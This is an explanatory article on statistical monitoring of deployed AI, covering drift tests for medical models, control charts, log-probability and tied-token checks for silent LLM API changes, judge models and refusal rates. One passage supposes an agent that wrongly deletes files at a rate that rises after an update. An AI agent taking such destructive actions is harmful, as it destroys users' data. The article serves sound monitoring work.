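Only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They argue that the usual occasional manual checks find problems after patients have already been harmed, and that average scores hide failures in particular groups.

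One proposal treats monitoring as a set of hypothesis tests with stated error rates. One kind of test checks whether the patients or the outcomes have changed. Another checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin that doctors consider important. A third compares the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correct predictions, which can reveal errors that have moved from one group to another while the average stayed the same.

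Dolin and colleagues also consider letting the model keep learning from new data instead. They object that this needs a steady supply of correct answers and leaves regulators with a model that keeps changing. Earlier examples also showed that a system that adapts to recent data can adapt to a fault.

A test that compares two samples once is not designed for repeated use. If a hospital runs one every week with a 5% false-alarm probability, it should expect two or three false alarms a year, or about 26 if it tests ten patient groups. Dolin and colleagues mention methods that control errors across many tests. A control chart accounts for repeated checks directly, because its average run length is the average number of checks before an alarm.

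The e-detector described earlier can monitor a model's error rate with few assumptions. Suppose the normal error rate is at most 10%, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 15%. Each wrong answer multiplies the statistic by 1.5, and each right one by 0.944. With a fault-free ARL of at least 370, detection takes roughly 480 graded answers. As with the queue, the ARL guarantee requires that the chance of an error, given all earlier answers, stay at or below 10%.

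### Outcomes that come late, rarely or altered

Grading the 480 answers is often the most laborious part. At three minutes per answer, a person needs 24 hours to grade them all. In medicine, the wait for outcomes can be a bigger problem than the grading work. Forecasts of whether patients will die within 90 days can't all be graded until the 90 days are over, so even a perfect chart would detect a drop in accuracy three months late.

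Dolin and colleagues describe several substitutes for the real outcome. Hospitals can use an earlier event, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, or billing codes and laboratory results. These are available sooner but are noisier, and their relationship to the real outcome may also change. Hospitals can also choose which cases to send for expert review. A model makes more errors on cases where its predictions are uncertain, so if reviewers switch from random cases to uncertain ones, the measured error rate rises even if there is no fault.

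Other methods don't need outcomes. Guan and colleagues list tracking the model's average confidence, the entropy of its predictions (how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers) and how often it predicts each class. A sudden drop in confidence is a good reason to investigate, but all three measures can stay normal when a model becomes confidently wrong.

The same review reports that GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of questions from a radiology exam when researchers asked them again several months later. Language models choose words partly at random, so this figure alone does not show that the model had changed. The researchers would also need to know how many answers change between two runs on the same day.

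Outcomes that the model has influenced are the hardest to use. Suppose a model forecasts a 20% risk of sepsis for a group of patients, and doctors respond with early treatment that halves the risk, so only 10% develop sepsis. A calibration CUSUM tuned to detect a halving of the odds, with a fault-free ARL of 200, would raise an alarm after roughly 150 such patients, although the forecasts were right and the treatment worked. The operator could restrict the chart to untreated patients, but doctors presumably left them untreated because they looked healthier.

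A model's influence on decisions can also hide its errors. If a clinic takes biopsies only when the model flags a mammogram, the cancers the model misses go unrecorded until they cause symptoms. In the meantime, the model's measured sensitivity would look almost perfect.

### Testing whether a language model has changed

A company that uses a language model through another company's API cannot see the servers and may not hear about updates, but it can send the same prompt at regular intervals and compare the replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the prompt "x" and asks for a single token. The test records the log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the most likely tokens.

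Token log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because other users' requests share the same batch. The test therefore averages each token's log-probability over a set of replies, computes the average difference between an earlier and a later set, and checks whether randomly regrouping the replies produces differences as large.

The researchers compared this method with two others on 290 altered versions of five small models. The alterations included extra training, random noise and deleted weights. Accuracy in the table is the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost is for one year of hourly queries at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

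| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 real endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider, every hour for more than four months. The alarm rule, which resembles a Shewhart chart, compares the last 24 replies with the 24 before them. It raises an alarm if the difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of them. Two of the companies the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply.

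Because the rule compares each day with the previous one, it would probably miss a provider moving 1% of its traffic to a new model each day. Comparing each day with a fixed reference would help. The researchers also suggest trying a CUSUM.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. For the others, they look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely, and set the model to always pick the most likely token. Tiny numerical differences then decide the reply, so it varies from one request to the next. Even a small change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token comes back every time.

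Such prompts are easy to find by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different replies. This yielded at least one prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints. Each check then uses three replies to each of five prompts. For an evenly tied prompt, three replies agree by chance a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence. All five prompts show such agreement by chance only about once in 1,000 checks, or once in nearly three years with one check a day.

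This method detected altered models with an accuracy of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best alternative that also used only the replies cost $67 and reached 0.88. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. The public log of one provider, Together AI, confirmed that one of these was the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one. The study counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so an operator using the same rule would wait at least four days for an alarm.

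Both methods are sensitive enough to react to harmless changes. The log-probability test can detect a single extra training step, and one of its 37 alarms probably reflected a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text. An alarm shows only that something changed, so the user still has to test whether the answers are worse.

Control charts of test-prompt outputs can miss harmful changes. Anthropic's routing error at first sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, so an hourly test prompt would have reached them about once every five days. A chart that tracks only the first token would also miss the change if a provider made answers shorter without altering that token.

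### Evaluation scores, judges, refusals and agents

An evaluation with known answers measures something closer to what users want. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and each run uses 100 new questions. The score then has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so a 3-point drop is a shift of 0.75 standard deviations. A CUSUM with the usual settings would take about 17 runs to detect the drop, or three or four runs with 1,000 questions each.

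How often an operator can run such tests depends on cost. DailyBench, which ran a broad evaluation on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to the log-probability study by Chauvin and colleagues. A company could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a volunteer. The algebra test in the table would cost about $14 a year if run daily instead of hourly, though it covers only algebra.

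A second language model can grade real answers much more cheaply than people can, but its mistakes make changes in the error rate harder to detect. Suppose the true error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. With perfect grading, a chart would need about 290 answers to detect this. If the grading model misgrades 10% of both correct and incorrect answers, the measured rate rises only from 14% to 18%, and the chart needs about 960. The grading model may also change when its provider updates it, which an operator can check by having it regrade the same set of past answers each week.

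Refusals and answer lengths are quick to measure. A rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3% takes about 2,700 answers to detect, which a busy service produces in minutes. Both measures also depend on what users ask, so a news event can shift them without any change to the model.

Charts are less suitable for rare, harmful actions by agents. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file in one of every 10,000 tasks, and an update raises the rate to one in 1,000. If false alarms are limited to one per million tasks, the best CUSUM would need nearly 10,000 tasks to detect the change, and the agent would have made about ten wrong deletions by then. Requiring confirmation before each deletion could prevent them.

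### Output signals beside resource metrics

The signals differ most in which failures they can reveal and how quickly. The delays in the table are rough and depend on the size of the fault and the amount of traffic.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Delay | Reads users' content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource metrics | Faults that change load, speed or power | Seconds to days | No |
| Short test prompts | A changed model or serving software | A day to several days | No |
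| Answer length and refusals | Changed behaviour, for better or worse | Minutes to hours | Only for refusals |
| Scheduled evaluations | Lower accuracy on chosen questions | Days to weeks | No |
| Graded answers or real outcomes | Lower accuracy in actual use | Days to years | Yes |

Each signal also has its own false alarms. Resource charts react to harmless changes in traffic, test prompt results react to harmless software updates, and outcome charts react to new kinds of patients or better treatment.

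Signals that don't come from users' conversations are better for privacy. Storing log-probabilities from real conversations instead of the text would still be unsafe because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, researchers have shown that they can reconstruct prompts from log-probabilities. Test prompts avoid this problem because the operator writes them.

Besides their advantages in price and privacy, resource metrics cover every request, while a test prompt covers only the conditions its author thought of. For example, sending "x" every hour would never have reproduced the caching bug in Claude Code, which required a long idle session, but the bug did cause extra cache misses, which are a resource metric.

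Operators can also run the cheap tests on each of their own servers, which outsiders can't do. Hourly log-probability checks on all 125 servers in the earlier example would cost $17.50 a year, or 14 cents per server. The operator could then compare the servers with each other, as Minder does with training machines. A server with the wrong model or a faulty setting could stand out within a day, even if it handled only 0.8% of the traffic.
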